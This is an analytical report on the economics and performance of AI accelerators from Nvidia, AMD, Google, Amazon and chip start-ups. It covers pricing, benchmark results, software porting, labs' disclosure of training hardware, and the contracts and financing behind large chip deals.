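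Even that 13% is uncertain. An AMD rack has about twice as much conventional memory as an Nvidia rack, and the companies that assemble AMD's racks buy half of it themselves, without the protection of AMD's contracts. If memory prices rise, the increase will cost AMD's customers more than Nvidia's. Nishball, Patel and Cheang reported in *AI Value Capture* (May 2026) that memory prices had risen sixfold in a year.

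Older chips had much larger price gaps. The table combines price estimates from Epoch AI with each chip's rating in H100-equivalents.

| Chip | Estimated price | H100-equivalents | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | 1.00 | $25,000 |
| AMD MI300X | $12,500 | 1.32 | $9,500 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.67 | $5,900 |
| Google TPU v6e | $4,100 | 0.93 | $4,400 |

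The Google and Amazon figures are roughly what those companies pay for their own chips, so no outside customer could buy at these prices. AMD's figure is a real selling price, 62% below Nvidia's for the same rated computing power, but AMD's market share never rose much above a tenth. This is partly because the MI300 chips reached only 50–70% of their rated speed in tests that SemiAnalysis designed to get the most out of them, while Nvidia's H100 generation reached about 80%. That difference explains only some of the price gap, so buyers were evidently also paying for Nvidia's software and for the confidence that their systems would work.

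A chip can be worth buying for one part of a lab's work without being cheaper for all of it, as Amazon's Trainium2 appears to show. According to SemiAnalysis, Trainium2 lagged behind Nvidia's systems in many ways but offered more memory bandwidth for its total cost of ownership. That suited Anthropic's plans for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model generates a lot of text. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025) describes the next chip, Trainium3, as also optimized for performance per dollar of ownership cost.

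### Discounts won by the threat of switching

An AI company may save money on Nvidia's hardware just by having an alternative. Patel and colleagues claimed in *TPUv7* that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its entire Nvidia fleet before it deployed any TPUs.

The 30% doesn't seem to be an ordinary discount. Patel and colleagues argue that Nvidia prefers investing in leading AI labs to cutting prices, because a lower gross margin would alarm its shareholders. Counting such an investment as a saving is generous, since Nvidia gets shares in return and OpenAI's other owners are left with a smaller stake. Nvidia might also have invested without any threat from Google. The claim is plausible evidence of bargaining power, but 30% probably overestimates the price cut, and smaller buyers can't expect the same treatment.

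Rubin's price is some evidence of a broader effect. Nishball and colleagues calculated that a cloud company had to rent out a Rubin GPU for at least $4.92 an hour to earn its usual return. Customers could pay up to $12.25 an hour before Rubin cost more per operation than a GB300. Nvidia could therefore have charged considerably more for the hardware, and the study suggests that Rubin would still have been a good deal for buyers at a price about 40% higher.

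Nishball and colleagues think that Nvidia held back partly to avoid driving customers to other chips and partly because competition authorities were already watching it. They can't tell how much each motive contributed. They also point out that Anthropic and others still have to buy from Nvidia, because shortages of memory and wafers limit the supply of TPUs and Trainium chips. These shortages limit how hard such customers can bargain with Nvidia.

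Nvidia's margin has started to slip, though it isn't clear that rivals are the cause. Tom's Hardware reports that the company expects a gross margin of 71–72% in the quarter ending in January 2027, because it is absorbing higher component costs to honor prices already agreed. It plans new prices for the following fiscal year and expects the margin to recover to 72–73%. When an analyst asked whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to protect its market share from custom accelerators, Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, avoided a direct answer.

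### How many chips a new design has to replace

A company that designs its own accelerator to avoid Nvidia's margin has to pay large fixed costs first. It needs a design team and a set of masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. If engineers find a serious error after production starts, the company may have to pay for new masks and wait months for corrected chips.

Software adds to the cost. Ibarra and colleagues report that engineers spent hundreds of hours tuning the TPU to run its first open-weight model well on a new software system. That is little work by industry standards, but Google had already spent more than a decade on compilers and tools that a newcomer would also have to build.

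The company also has to reserve parts and factory capacity in advance. If each chip cost as much to produce as a B200, the components and manufacturing for 100,000 chips would cost $640 million.

A simple calculation shows how many GPUs a custom chip has to replace before it pays off:

break-even number = fixed cost ÷ saving per GPU replaced

Live in the Future's *Nvidia's 75% Gross Margin Created 8 Custom Chip Programs* assumes a design cost of $500 million. The table uses that figure as a low case and $2 billion as a higher case that includes software and a permanent team. Neither is a measured cost. The higher figure is less than three weeks of Nvidia's operating expenses. The custom chip costs $12,800, including a 50% margin for a design partner such as Broadcom, and replaces a $32,000 B200 GPU.

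| Situation | Saving per GPU replaced | Break-even at $500 million | Break-even at $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom chip equals a B200 | $19,200 | 26,000 GPUs | 104,000 GPUs |
| Same, but Nvidia cuts its price by 30% | $9,600 | 52,000 GPUs | 208,000 GPUs |
| Custom chip is half as fast | $6,400 | 78,000 GPUs | 313,000 GPUs |
| Custom chip equals a B200, but Rubin is already on sale | $4,900 | 102,000 GPUs | 408,000 GPUs |
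| Half as fast, and Nvidia cuts its price by 30% | none | never | never |

The fourth row assumes that Rubin does the work of a B200 for 45% less, as in the comparison of rated operations above. In the last row, the company needs two custom chips for $25,600 to replace one GPU that now costs $22,400.

The largest companies can afford even the higher estimates. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in a single quarter of 2026, so Google can spread the cost of a design over many chips. Live in the Future calculates that at OpenAI's level of spending on inference, a $500 million design would pay for itself in 24 days. The investment is still risky, because the company has to spend the money long before the first chip runs, and the chip may be slow or late.

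At $2 billion, an AI lab that needs 100,000 accelerators roughly breaks even if its chip matches the B200 and Nvidia does nothing, and it loses money in every other row. Delay is especially costly because Nvidia releases a new chip nearly every year. Even Google, after a decade of practice, made Ironwood generally available about a year after Blackwell. A newcomer that was equally late would have to sell or use most of its chips in competition with the next generation of GPUs, and then pay for another design.

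## Benchmark tests: rival chips on the same work

A custom chip can match a B200 on some work and run at half its speed on other work. In some 2026 tests, AMD's and Google's chips generated text more cheaply than Nvidia's, while in others Nvidia's generated it several times more cheaply. Software causes much of this variation, so how a rival compares with Nvidia can change within weeks.

### Why rated speed misleads

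Nvidia's H200 has the same processor die as the H100, and therefore the same rated speed, but larger and faster memory. The memory alone gives it up to 1.9 times the H100's throughput on Llama 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, according to Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*. Throughput is the number of tokens a chip generates per second across all its users. Faster memory shortens the wait for weights during decode, and larger memory leaves room for more users' conversations.

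Links between chips matter because many of the largest models are mixtures of experts. Each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, or experts, and these are often on other chips, so the chips constantly send tokens to one another. A standard Nvidia server connects only eight GPUs through NVLink, Nvidia's own high-speed link, and larger groups have to use slower networks, as jianyuh explains in *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026). The NVL72 rack connects 72 GPUs through NVLink, and each Blackwell GPU in it can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others.

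Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which Epoch AI's *AI chips* page dates to November 9, 2026, accounts for memory and interconnect. On this index, a GB300 scores eight times as high as an H200, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, although its rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic is only about 2.5 times as high. Rubin scores about 2.2 times as high as the GB300.

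The index leaves out software maturity, where most of Nvidia's rivals are weakest. NDTV Profit reports that JPMorgan's Michael Cembalest cited a similar comparison in which AMD ranked ahead of Nvidia. If that comparison also left out software, it probably overstates what customers get from AMD's hardware.

### Eight platforms in one study

*The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares eight platforms, including several designs that rarely appear in public benchmarks. The researchers, from Harvard and Meta, wanted physical access so they could measure power and inspect the hardware, which they couldn't do through an online service, but they didn't get it for every platform.

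| Platform | How the researchers used it | Memory for weights (GB per accelerator) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 and H100 | Servers with eight GPUs | 80 |
| AMD MI300X | Servers with eight GPUs | 192 |
| Cerebras CS-3 | One wafer, with an online service for Llama 70B | 44 |
| SambaNova SN-40 | Online service only, with older SN-30 racks for power tests | 64 |
| Groq | One rack of 72 chips, with an online service for newer models | 0.23 |
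| Gaudi, first generation | Rented from Amazon's cloud | 32 |
| Google TPU v5e | Rented from Google's cloud | 16 |

The main workloads were three Llama models with 7, 8 and 70 billion weights. Golden and colleagues measured the time per token, the power used in prefill and decode, and the time needed to prepare a model for each chip. They also ran single operations, such as one matrix multiplication, to find out which ones each chip ran fast.

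With the 8-billion-parameter model and few users, Cerebras needed 23% of the H100's time per token, Groq 30% and SambaNova 49%. The Groq and SambaNova figures come from online services. Cerebras was only about 4.4 times as fast as the H100, even though one wafer has 63 times the H100's rated arithmetic speed and more than 6,000 times its memory bandwidth.

The study's best-known finding, that no chip is best for everything, comes from calculations based on the chips' specifications. For Llama 70B with inputs of 128,000 tokens, Cerebras offered the best combination of speed and energy use at small batch sizes, while SambaNova, AMD, Nvidia and Google did better at larger ones. The batch size at which they overtook Cerebras depended on input length and model size. With a 405-billion-weight model, the H100 and MI300X were already among the best choices for a single user. The researchers couldn't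 test most of these combinations because the physical machines didn't allow them to vary the batch size freely.

Groq's performance on large models depends heavily on the links between chips. Its chip multiplied matrices 14 times as fast as an H100 in the single-operation tests, but it has so little memory that a large model has to be spread over hundreds of chips. Llama 70B needs from 2 to 576 accelerators, depending on the platform. Groq would be among the best platforms for decode if data moved between chips instantly, but it no longer was once Golden and colleagues added realistic communication times.

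Some of the specialized machines also draw a lot of power when idle. Idle Nvidia and AMD GPUs drew 20% of their rated maximum, compared with 30% for Gaudi, 40% for SambaNova and 80% for Cerebras. The paper calls this 10–60% higher idle power, evidently meaning percentage points. A Cerebras system has to be busy about 34% of the time to match the energy per token of a cluster of 32 H100s. A popular chatbot can easily generate that much work, but a university department might not.

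Preparing a model to run took up to 5,000 times as long on the newer designs as on GPUs. On Groq it could take more than 75 minutes, and the time grew in proportion to the number of chips. This is a serious obstacle for researchers who change their models every day, though it hardly matters to a company that serves one model for months. Getting a Llama model to run on nine Groq racks took about a year and a half of coordination, and only versions that Groq's engineers had compiled by hand worked.

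Several of the chips were old by the time the study came out. The A100 dates from 2020, and the researchers used the first Gaudi because Amazon's cloud offered no newer one. A single generation can make a big difference. According to SemiAnalysis, when each user gets 18 tokens per second on one version of the Chinese model Kimi K2, AMD's MI355X generates 2,256 tokens a second, compared with 416 for the older MI300X. The newer chip also lowers the cost per million tokens from $0.63 to $0.18.

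New software can also reduce the speed advantage of the specialized chips. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes TileRT, which runs all the steps of decode as one continuous GPU program. On a single server of Nvidia B200s, it reached up to 500 tokens a second per user, about three times as fast as a GB300 rack with ordinary software. The study is therefore better evidence for comparing kinds of design than for choosing a product to buy now.

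### InferenceX: Nvidia against AMD

SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, the most detailed public test of current chips. It repeats the tests as software changes because fixed benchmarks soon go out of date and companies often enter software built only for the test, as its *About InferenceX* explains. In August 2026 InferenceX covered six Nvidia systems and three AMD chips but no custom accelerators, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*.

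Its newest workload, AgentX, imitates coding agents. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (*AgentX*, 2026) recorded 393 work sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, removed the private content and replayed the pattern of requests on each system. These sessions demand a lot of memory because the agent keeps returning to a long history. On one model, half of all requests had more than 88,000 input tokens, while the typical answer had about 400.

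The table compares AMD's MI355X with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in August 2026 on four Chinese models with openly available weights. The results varied enormously from model to model.

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About level with the B200 on performance per dollar until August 21, then behind after Nvidia's software improved |
| Kimi K3 | Better performance per dollar than the GB300 at response times of 40–60 seconds, using AMD's own serving software |
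| GLM 5.3 | Nvidia up to 5 times more cost-efficient at 150 tokens per second per user |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Nvidia over 20 times better at 90 tokens per second per user |

On GLM 5.3, AMD's software left its chips so far behind Nvidia's that Nvidia would have been cheaper even if AMD's chips had been free, because the operator would still have paid for power and buildings.

That comparison used SGLang, a popular open-source program for serving models. With AMD's own program, ATOM, the MI355X beat the GB300 on GLM 5.3 at some speeds. Quilici and colleagues add that most AI labs don't want to use ATOM in production because it lacks many features. AMD's hardware can evidently perform much better than it does for most customers.

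By November AMD had caught up with Nvidia on the cost of serving GLM, at least at 100 tokens per second per user. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* lists the MI355X at 2.8 cents per million tokens, the B200 at 2.9 and the B300 at 3.0. But on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the MI355X costs 138% more than the B200, according to SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs*, a similar page for 50 tokens per second. At 200 tokens per second, with shorter inputs, SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* reports that the MI355X can't serve that model.

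Benchmarks have so many settings that each company can find a favorable comparison. In March 2026 Nvidia advertised the GB300 with InferenceX data based on 4-bit numbers and a technique that predicts several tokens ahead, then checks them together. AMD recalculated the comparison with 8-bit numbers and without this prediction, and the MI355X came out cheaper, as Hardwareluxx's *GTC 2026* (2026) recounts. Both settings are legitimate, but a buyer learns more from a test that uses the model and response speed the buyer needs.

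### InferenceX: Google's TPU

In September SemiAnalysis published its first InferenceX results for a custom accelerator, Google's Ironwood TPU. Ibarra and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 397B with 8-bit numbers. At 100 tokens per second per user, a million tokens cost $0.181 on Ironwood, $0.222 on Nvidia's B200 and $0.276 on its B300. These figures are based on the estimated cost to an outside buyer, so they suggest that Google's customers can get some of the TPU's savings.

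Ironwood was usually slower than the B200, but its lower hourly cost offset this. At 20 tokens per second per user, it was slightly faster and delivered about 50% more tokens per dollar. However, users waited an average of 5.4 seconds for an answer to begin, compared with 3.75 seconds on the B200.

The test left out two of Nvidia's advantages. Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which is faster but lowers quality somewhat, and Nvidia still leads in that mode. Nvidia's racks can also run prefill and decode on separate groups of GPUs, so operators can tune each group for its task. A GB300 rack set up this way had about 30% better performance per dollar than Ironwood at medium response times, even when Ibarra and colleagues priced the TPU at Google's internal cost.

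The results also cover only one model, Qwen3.5. Google's engineers had tuned their software for it first, and Ibarra and colleagues say it makes sense to start with models that suit the hardware. They expect Ironwood to catch up with the GB300 racks once outside customers can separate prefill and decode on it too.

### MLPerf and training

InferenceX doesn't cover training. The standard public test for training is MLPerf Training, which measures how quickly a system trains a model to a set level of quality, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. MLCommons is an industry consortium, and companies choose which of its tests to enter.

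In the June 2026 round of MLPerf Training, v6.0, Nvidia had the fastest time in all seven tests. It was the only chip designer to enter every one, according to Nvidia's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*, so it had little competition in some of them. AMD came close in the tests it entered. Digital Applied's *MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026) puts AMD's MI355X 5–6% behind Nvidia's B200 on the main language-model tests. That gap is much smaller than the worst ones in InferenceX, perhaps because AMD had months to prepare for a few known tests.

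The latest inference round, v6.1, included the first results for Rubin. Nvidia reports 2.5 to 3.7 times the performance of the GB300, with each GPU drawing 64% more power, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1*. AMD has since claimed that its MI455X is up to 30% faster than Rubin on the model DeepSeek-R1. PCQuest's *AMD challenges Nvidia with new Instinct MI400 GPUs* notes that AMD compared its own lab measurement with Nvidia's earlier published result. The test also did not account for response times.

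### What CUDA and NVLink provide

Developers usually write a model in PyTorch, an open-source framework, as a series of operations such as multiplying two tables of numbers. For each operation, PyTorch calls a kernel, a small program that runs on the chip. Nvidia's libraries supply kernels that its engineers have tuned for years. cuBLAS handles matrix multiplication, cuDNN handles other common neural-network operations, and NCCL moves data between GPUs. CUDA's compiler turns kernels into machine instructions, and its runtime software loads them, manages memory and schedules work. Profiling tools help programmers find what slows a program down.

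Most companies that serve open models use vLLM or SGLang, which contain ready-made code for each popular model, so they never write their own kernels. According to Ibarra and colleagues, both projects concentrate on Nvidia when a new model comes out, and their first-day support for AMD is passable. A company that buys Nvidia's chips can therefore usually run the newest model immediately.

A small gap in this software can hurt performance. Coding agents reuse long histories, and an operator can save GPU memory by moving parts of them to the server's ordinary memory. Nvidia's software could copy many pieces in one batch. ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, lacked a matching function until version 7.14, so vLLM had to copy the pieces one at a time. For this reason, none of AMD's best results on the model MiniMax M3 involved moving history to ordinary memory, while all of Nvidia's best results with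 more than 20 simultaneous sessions did.

Nvidia's rivals now have their own alternatives to NVLink. Google's links connect up to 9,216 Ironwood chips, though a message may have to pass through several chips on the way. AMD's new Helios rack connects 72 MI455X GPUs at 1.8 terabytes a second in each direction, about the same as Nvidia's Rubin rack. Before Helios, AMD had connected at most eight GPUs together this way.

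AMD has had more trouble building the rack than designing it. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) reports that signals weaken so much on the way to the switches that up to 85% of the links need an extra chip to restore the signal. Each rack needs more than 550 of these chips, all from Broadcom, which also supplies the switches.

### Moving a model to another chip

Before a chip can be tested on a model, programmers have to get the model running on it. PyTorch has more than 3,000 operations, and Golden and colleagues found that SambaNova's and Groq's software supported only a few hundred. Programmers have to replace each missing operation with a combination of supported ones. Getting a model running is much easier on AMD's GPUs and Google's TPUs, because both companies have invested in PyTorch support.

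A model that runs on a chip may still run slowly because its matrices are the wrong size for the hardware. Ironwood multiplies in blocks of 256 by 256 numbers and fills any unused space with zeros. Many models split the calculation that relates tokens to one another into parts 128 numbers wide, which leaves half of each block empty. OpenAI's gpt-oss uses parts 64 numbers wide and can reach at most 25% of the chip's speed in that step. Nvidia's GPUs work in smaller blocks and lose almost no speed. Model designers chose these widths with GPUs in mind, so even an openly published model can favor Nvidia's hardware.

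Engineers then write new kernels and decide how to divide the model among the chips. In one test on Ironwood, changing the size of the blocks in which a kernel processed its data raised decode speed by 49%. According to Ibarra and colleagues, tuning takes weeks if the model's dimensions suit the TPU, and otherwise the model needs new kernels before it can even match a GPU.

The improvements also have to work together, which according to jianyuh is AMD's main problem, since techniques that work well separately often fail in combination. A later update can also break something that used to run. Nvidia's code goes through thorough automatic tests before vLLM accepts a change. AMD had aimed to match at least 90% of those tests by July 2026, but Shan and colleagues report that progress reversed that month after managers moved computers away from the team.

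### Can AI do the porting?

The three-day move to AMD's GPUs that Cembalest cites is the experience of one unnamed developer. Shan and colleagues report a similar account from Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, who described using Claude over a weekend to get the company's inference software running on AMD hardware. The two accounts could describe the same case.

Unlike most companies, Anthropic already ran its models on Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium chips, so its software was probably easier to move than code written for CUDA alone. It also has a reason to publicize the result, because it sells Claude.

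Getting software to run is only the start of the work. When Anthropic agreed to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's MI455X GPUs, the two companies also announced a multiyear project in which Claude will help tune workloads and speed up the development of ROCm, according to AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026). The project's length suggests that much work remained after the weekend.

Still, AI may well lower the barrier. A program can check whether a kernel gives the right answer and how long it takes to run, so an AI agent can test hundreds of versions. Golden and colleagues expect language models to write optimized kernels much faster than human engineers can. Shan and colleagues think AMD is well placed to benefit because its compiler and most of its kernels are open source, so agents can read and change them.

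One engineer can now run dozens of agents at once, but each needs GPUs to test its code on, and AMD doesn't have enough. Shan and colleagues estimate that AMD has less than a tenth of the stable computing capacity that Nvidia provides for its own software developers. The MI455X adds to the load because its machine instructions differ from the MI355X's, so it needs its own kernels. The new instructions resemble those of Nvidia's Hopper chips, though, and XPU.pub expects the similar design to make switching easier.

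AI can also speed up Nvidia's own software work. On DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the cost of running AgentX on AMD's MI355X fell by 40% between mid-October and November. On Nvidia's B300 it fell by 56%, measured from a result ten days older, so AMD lost ground despite improving quickly. The test doesn't show how much of either gain came from AI.

Whether porting takes three days or three months makes little difference to a large lab with a contract worth billions. Faster porting could matter more to smaller companies that have no kernel engineers and have had to buy whatever vLLM supports best. If an AI agent can get them 80% of a chip's performance in a week, a chip that costs half as much becomes a sensible purchase. AMD's results on open models suggest this isn't yet routine.

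### Supply, reliability and long training runs

Benchmarks compare chips that are already available to test, so they don't measure how easily buyers can get them. The MI455X may match Rubin in AMD's laboratory, but in July Shan and colleagues reported that production of Helios racks was rising slowly because of cable and connection problems. InferenceX also uses standard estimates of ownership costs, which differ from what the largest customers pay. AMD has promised OpenAI and Meta shares that could repay about 105% of what they spend if they buy enough and AMD's stock reaches $600, but a small cloud company can't get those terms.

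A chip can do well in a short test and still be a bad purchase, because hardware faults may take months to appear. After the MI300X, Microsoft skipped the next two generations of AMD's accelerators, partly because of poor software and partly because the memory from Samsung was unreliable. It has only now started buying them again, with the MI455X.

Short tests leave out the most when they measure training. According to Nvidia, 8,192 GB300 GPUs completed the DeepSeek-V3 test in 2.02 minutes in the June MLPerf round, using about 276 GPU-hours. A frontier training run lasts for weeks and may use more than ten times as many chips. Some of those chips will fail during the run, and the operator has to replace them and restart from a saved copy without losing much work. Google can use optical switches to route around a failed TPU within seconds, an ability that a two-minute test barely measures.

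## The record so far: AI companies and chip start-ups outside Nvidia

Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs, so a company can complete a long frontier training run without Nvidia's chips. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. No start-up's chip has a comparable record, and the start-ups that have done best so far sell inference.

### Gemini and Claude

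Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists TPUs as the training hardware but doesn't rule out other chips. In November 2025, Google confirmed to the newsletter cafetechinenglish that the model "was fully trained on our custom TPUs" and that it ran only on TPUs at the time. Earlier Gemini models were also trained on TPUs but attracted less notice because they lagged behind OpenAI's.

Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, and Patel and colleagues call it the hardest job in AI hardware. Gemini 3, which was trained on TPUs, is therefore better evidence of what they can do in training than any short benchmark.

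Google also trained Gemini 4 Argon on TPUs, using its own JAX and Pathways software, according to the model card as summarized in *Gemini 4 Argon* by the blogger thezvi. He considers Argon a substantial advance for Google but still prefers the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Google took a long time to reach this point. According to Patel and colleagues, it realized in 2013 that using AI widely would mean doubling its number of data centers, and it put the first TPUs into production in 2016. Until 2023, it used them mainly to run recommendation models for search and advertising. Google therefore had a profitable use for its chips years before anyone used them to train a frontier language model. It also has its own AI lab, Google DeepMind. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat describes how the two designed the newest chips together, and says that Google has to guess several years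 ahead what models will need.

Anthropic (2026) states that it trains and runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, and matches each workload to the chip that suits it best. In a separate announcement in April 2026, Anthropic (2026) said it was using over a million Trainium2 chips "to train and serve Claude". Patel and colleagues report that Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 on several kinds of hardware, including TPUs.

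"Train" here can mean pretraining, reinforcement learning, or the many small experiments that come before a big run. Anthropic doesn't say which chips it used for which. Claude shows that a company can build a frontier model with a mix of chips, but not that it could do so with Trainium alone.

Using several kinds of chip also gives a lab more places to look for faults. Chips round numbers and order their additions differently, so the same model can give slightly different answers on different hardware, and the differences grow through the model's layers. In September 2025 Anthropic traced a period of poor answers from Claude partly to a compiler bug and a faulty setting on its TPU servers.

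### How little companies disclose

Most developers say even less about their hardware than Google and Anthropic do. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They used software to search each model's description, code and any attached paper for signs of the training hardware, such as mentions of CUDA or Trainium.

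More than 40% of the models showed no sign of which chips they were trained on. Signs of Nvidia's chips turned up in 1,581 of the 3,876 models in the final count, or 41%, and all other makers combined accounted for less than a fifth. These proportions are rough. The method could overcount Nvidia, because a mention of CUDA may come from code for running a model instead of training it. It also doesn't look for start-ups such as Cerebras and SambaNova. The models counted are popular downloads, which tend to be much smaller than frontier models.

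The training hardware for closed models is no easier to trace. Ríos and colleagues cite Epoch AI data in which it is known for only 38% of notable closed models, and for some of those the information didn't come from the developer. Amazon's Nova Pro, trained on a mix of Trainium and Nvidia chips, is one of the few documented cases. OpenAI, like Anthropic, has public links to Nvidia, TPUs and Trainium but doesn't say which hardware trained which model.

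Anthropic's prospectus for its planned stock-market listing names Trainium, TPUs and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD but does not break down its use of them, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it for research and development and less than a third for serving customers. Outsiders therefore know roughly what Anthropic spends on developing models, but not how much of that work runs on its cheaper chips.

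### Contracts and deliveries

Contracts are easier to track than training runs because sellers often announce them. The table lists Anthropic's and OpenAI's main agreements for chips from Nvidia's rivals, measured in gigawatts (GW) of electrical power.

| Buyer and chip | Announced | Size | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Google's Ironwood TPU | October 2025 | Up to 1 million chips, well over 1 GW | Large deliveries under way, with 1 GW planned for 2026 |
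| Anthropic: later TPUs | April 2026 | About 3.5 GW from 2027 | Broadcom now plans 5 GW for 2027 |
| Anthropic: Amazon's Trainium | April 2026 | Up to 5 GW | Nearly 1 GW planned by the end of 2026 |
| Anthropic: AMD's GPUs | July 2026 | Up to 2 GW | AMD was still struggling to raise rack production in July |
| OpenAI: its own chip, made with Broadcom | October 2025 | 10 GW | First chips shipped by August, with 1.3 GW planned for 2027 |
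| OpenAI: AMD's GPUs | October 2025 | 6 GW | First gigawatt due in the second half of 2026 |
| OpenAI: Cerebras's wafers | January 2026 | 0.75 GW | Capacity due in stages through 2028 |

The agreements add up to about 28 gigawatts. Even if every supplier keeps to its schedule, only about 3 gigawatts will be running at the end of 2026.

The TPU agreements have grown the fastest. Anthropic valued the October 2025 deal at tens of billions of dollars. In April it said only that it would add "multiple gigawatts" more; City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* (2026) put the figure at roughly 3.5. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026), by September Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, planned to deliver 5 gigawatts of Google's newer TPU 8i to Anthropic in 2027 and thought another 10 were possible in 2028. Tom's Hardware (2026) notes that the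 new TPUs add to Anthropic's Trainium capacity rather than replacing it.

Broadcom shipped Ironwood chips in high volume to both Google and Anthropic in the quarter that ended on August 2, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. Delivered chips may not be in use yet, however. Tan told analysts that Broadcom could ship significantly more but was holding back, partly because customers might not have buildings or memory ready in time.

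OpenAI's inference-only chip, Jalapeno, began shipping in the same quarter. Tan, who is selling the chip, claims that it outperforms Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems and runs frontier models at half the cost of a GPU. Outsiders haven't tested the chip, but his claim could be true, since OpenAI can fit the design to its own models and Broadcom takes a lower margin than Nvidia. Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026) reports that OpenAI may eventually let other companies use the chip, and that Anthropic has approached SK Hynix about memory for a chip of its own.

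AMD got into the frontier labs later, partly by promising customers shares. It made that promise to OpenAI, and in February 2026 it agreed to supply Meta with up to 6 gigawatts of GPU capacity on similar terms. Anthropic's order followed on July 22, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026).

Despite these deals, Anthropic still depends heavily on Nvidia. It expects to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of computing power in 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource*. The gigawatt of Ironwood and the nearly one gigawatt of Trainium would make up a little over half of that. When Anthropic ran short of capacity, it rented Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX under agreements that could cost up to $120.5 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026). Once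 all the capacity is delivered, Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month, roughly twice what it spent each month on all its compute in the first half of the year.

However, either side can cancel the SpaceX contracts with 90 days' notice after the first few months of 2027, so Anthropic could drop the GPUs once enough TPUs arrive. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, says Anthropic will probably want another 10 gigawatts instead, though it hasn't ordered them.

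### Who pays for the chips

A young AI lab can't easily borrow tens of billions of dollars on its own credit, so Nvidia's rivals have had to help finance their customers. In June 2026, Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone announced a $35 billion deal for more than one gigawatt of Anthropic's TPUs (Broadcom, 2026). They intend it to start a program of over 20 gigawatts through 2028 for customers including OpenAI. At the same price per gigawatt, the program would cost around $700 billion.

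According to Quartz (2026), Apollo set up a separate company for the deal, which raised debt and equity, bought the chips and leased them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, the company sells the chips. If the sale doesn't raise enough, Broadcom has to repay the holders of two classes of notes in full. Only a third class, worth $4.5 billion, has no guarantee from Broadcom.

The interest rates give some idea of what the guarantee is worth. The unguaranteed notes pay 8.5%, which is 2.75 percentage points more than the 5.75% on one of the guaranteed classes. On an Ironwood chip that costs $25,000 in a finished rack, the difference would come to about $690 in the first year, or 5% of what Anthropic pays to rent such a chip from Google. The guarantee may not account for all of the difference, because the unguaranteed notes may also be repaid last. But without the guarantee, lenders might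 not have offered such a large sum at any reasonable rate.

A second deal, for $63 billion, followed on October 26, with deliveries from 2027. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), Broadcom guarantees 72.5% of the outstanding amount. If Anthropic defaulted with $40 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. Broadcom's maximum liability is about $43 billion.

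Lenders have reason to worry about resale. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA points out that TPUs are harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's GPUs because fewer companies can use them. This adds to the potential losses of whoever bears the risk of default, which for now is largely Broadcom. Broadcom has also agreed to take up to $42 billion in Anthropic notes to cover lease payments, which would amount to lending its customer the money to pay for Broadcom's chips.

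Google has taken on similar risks by offering to cover the data-center rent of Fluidstack, a small cloud company that hosts TPUs for Anthropic, if Fluidstack couldn't pay. Patel and colleagues explain that Nvidia has invested in many other small cloud companies, which gives them a strong incentive to avoid its rivals' hardware. Google found its sites with former cryptocurrency miners, who already had electricity connections.

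Nvidia also supports the financing of some of its big customers, so Broadcom may have to do the same to compete. A chip start-up couldn't credibly promise to repay $30 billion if a customer failed, even if it had a chip as good as Ironwood at half the price.

### Five start-ups

About 150 companies were developing more than 200 AI chip designs in 2026, according to Jon Peddie Research figures that Huxiu cites. The five below are among the best known.

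**Graphcore**, a British company founded in 2016, promised a processor better suited to AI than a GPU, with thousands of small cores and their memory on the same die. It raised about $700 million, and investors valued it at $2.8 billion in 2020. Microsoft was an early customer but didn't stay. In 2022 Graphcore had sales of $2.7 million and lost more than $200 million. SoftBank bought the company in July 2024, reportedly for about $600 million, less than investors had put in. The chip had less than a gigabyte of fast memory, and the market moved to language models that needed far more.

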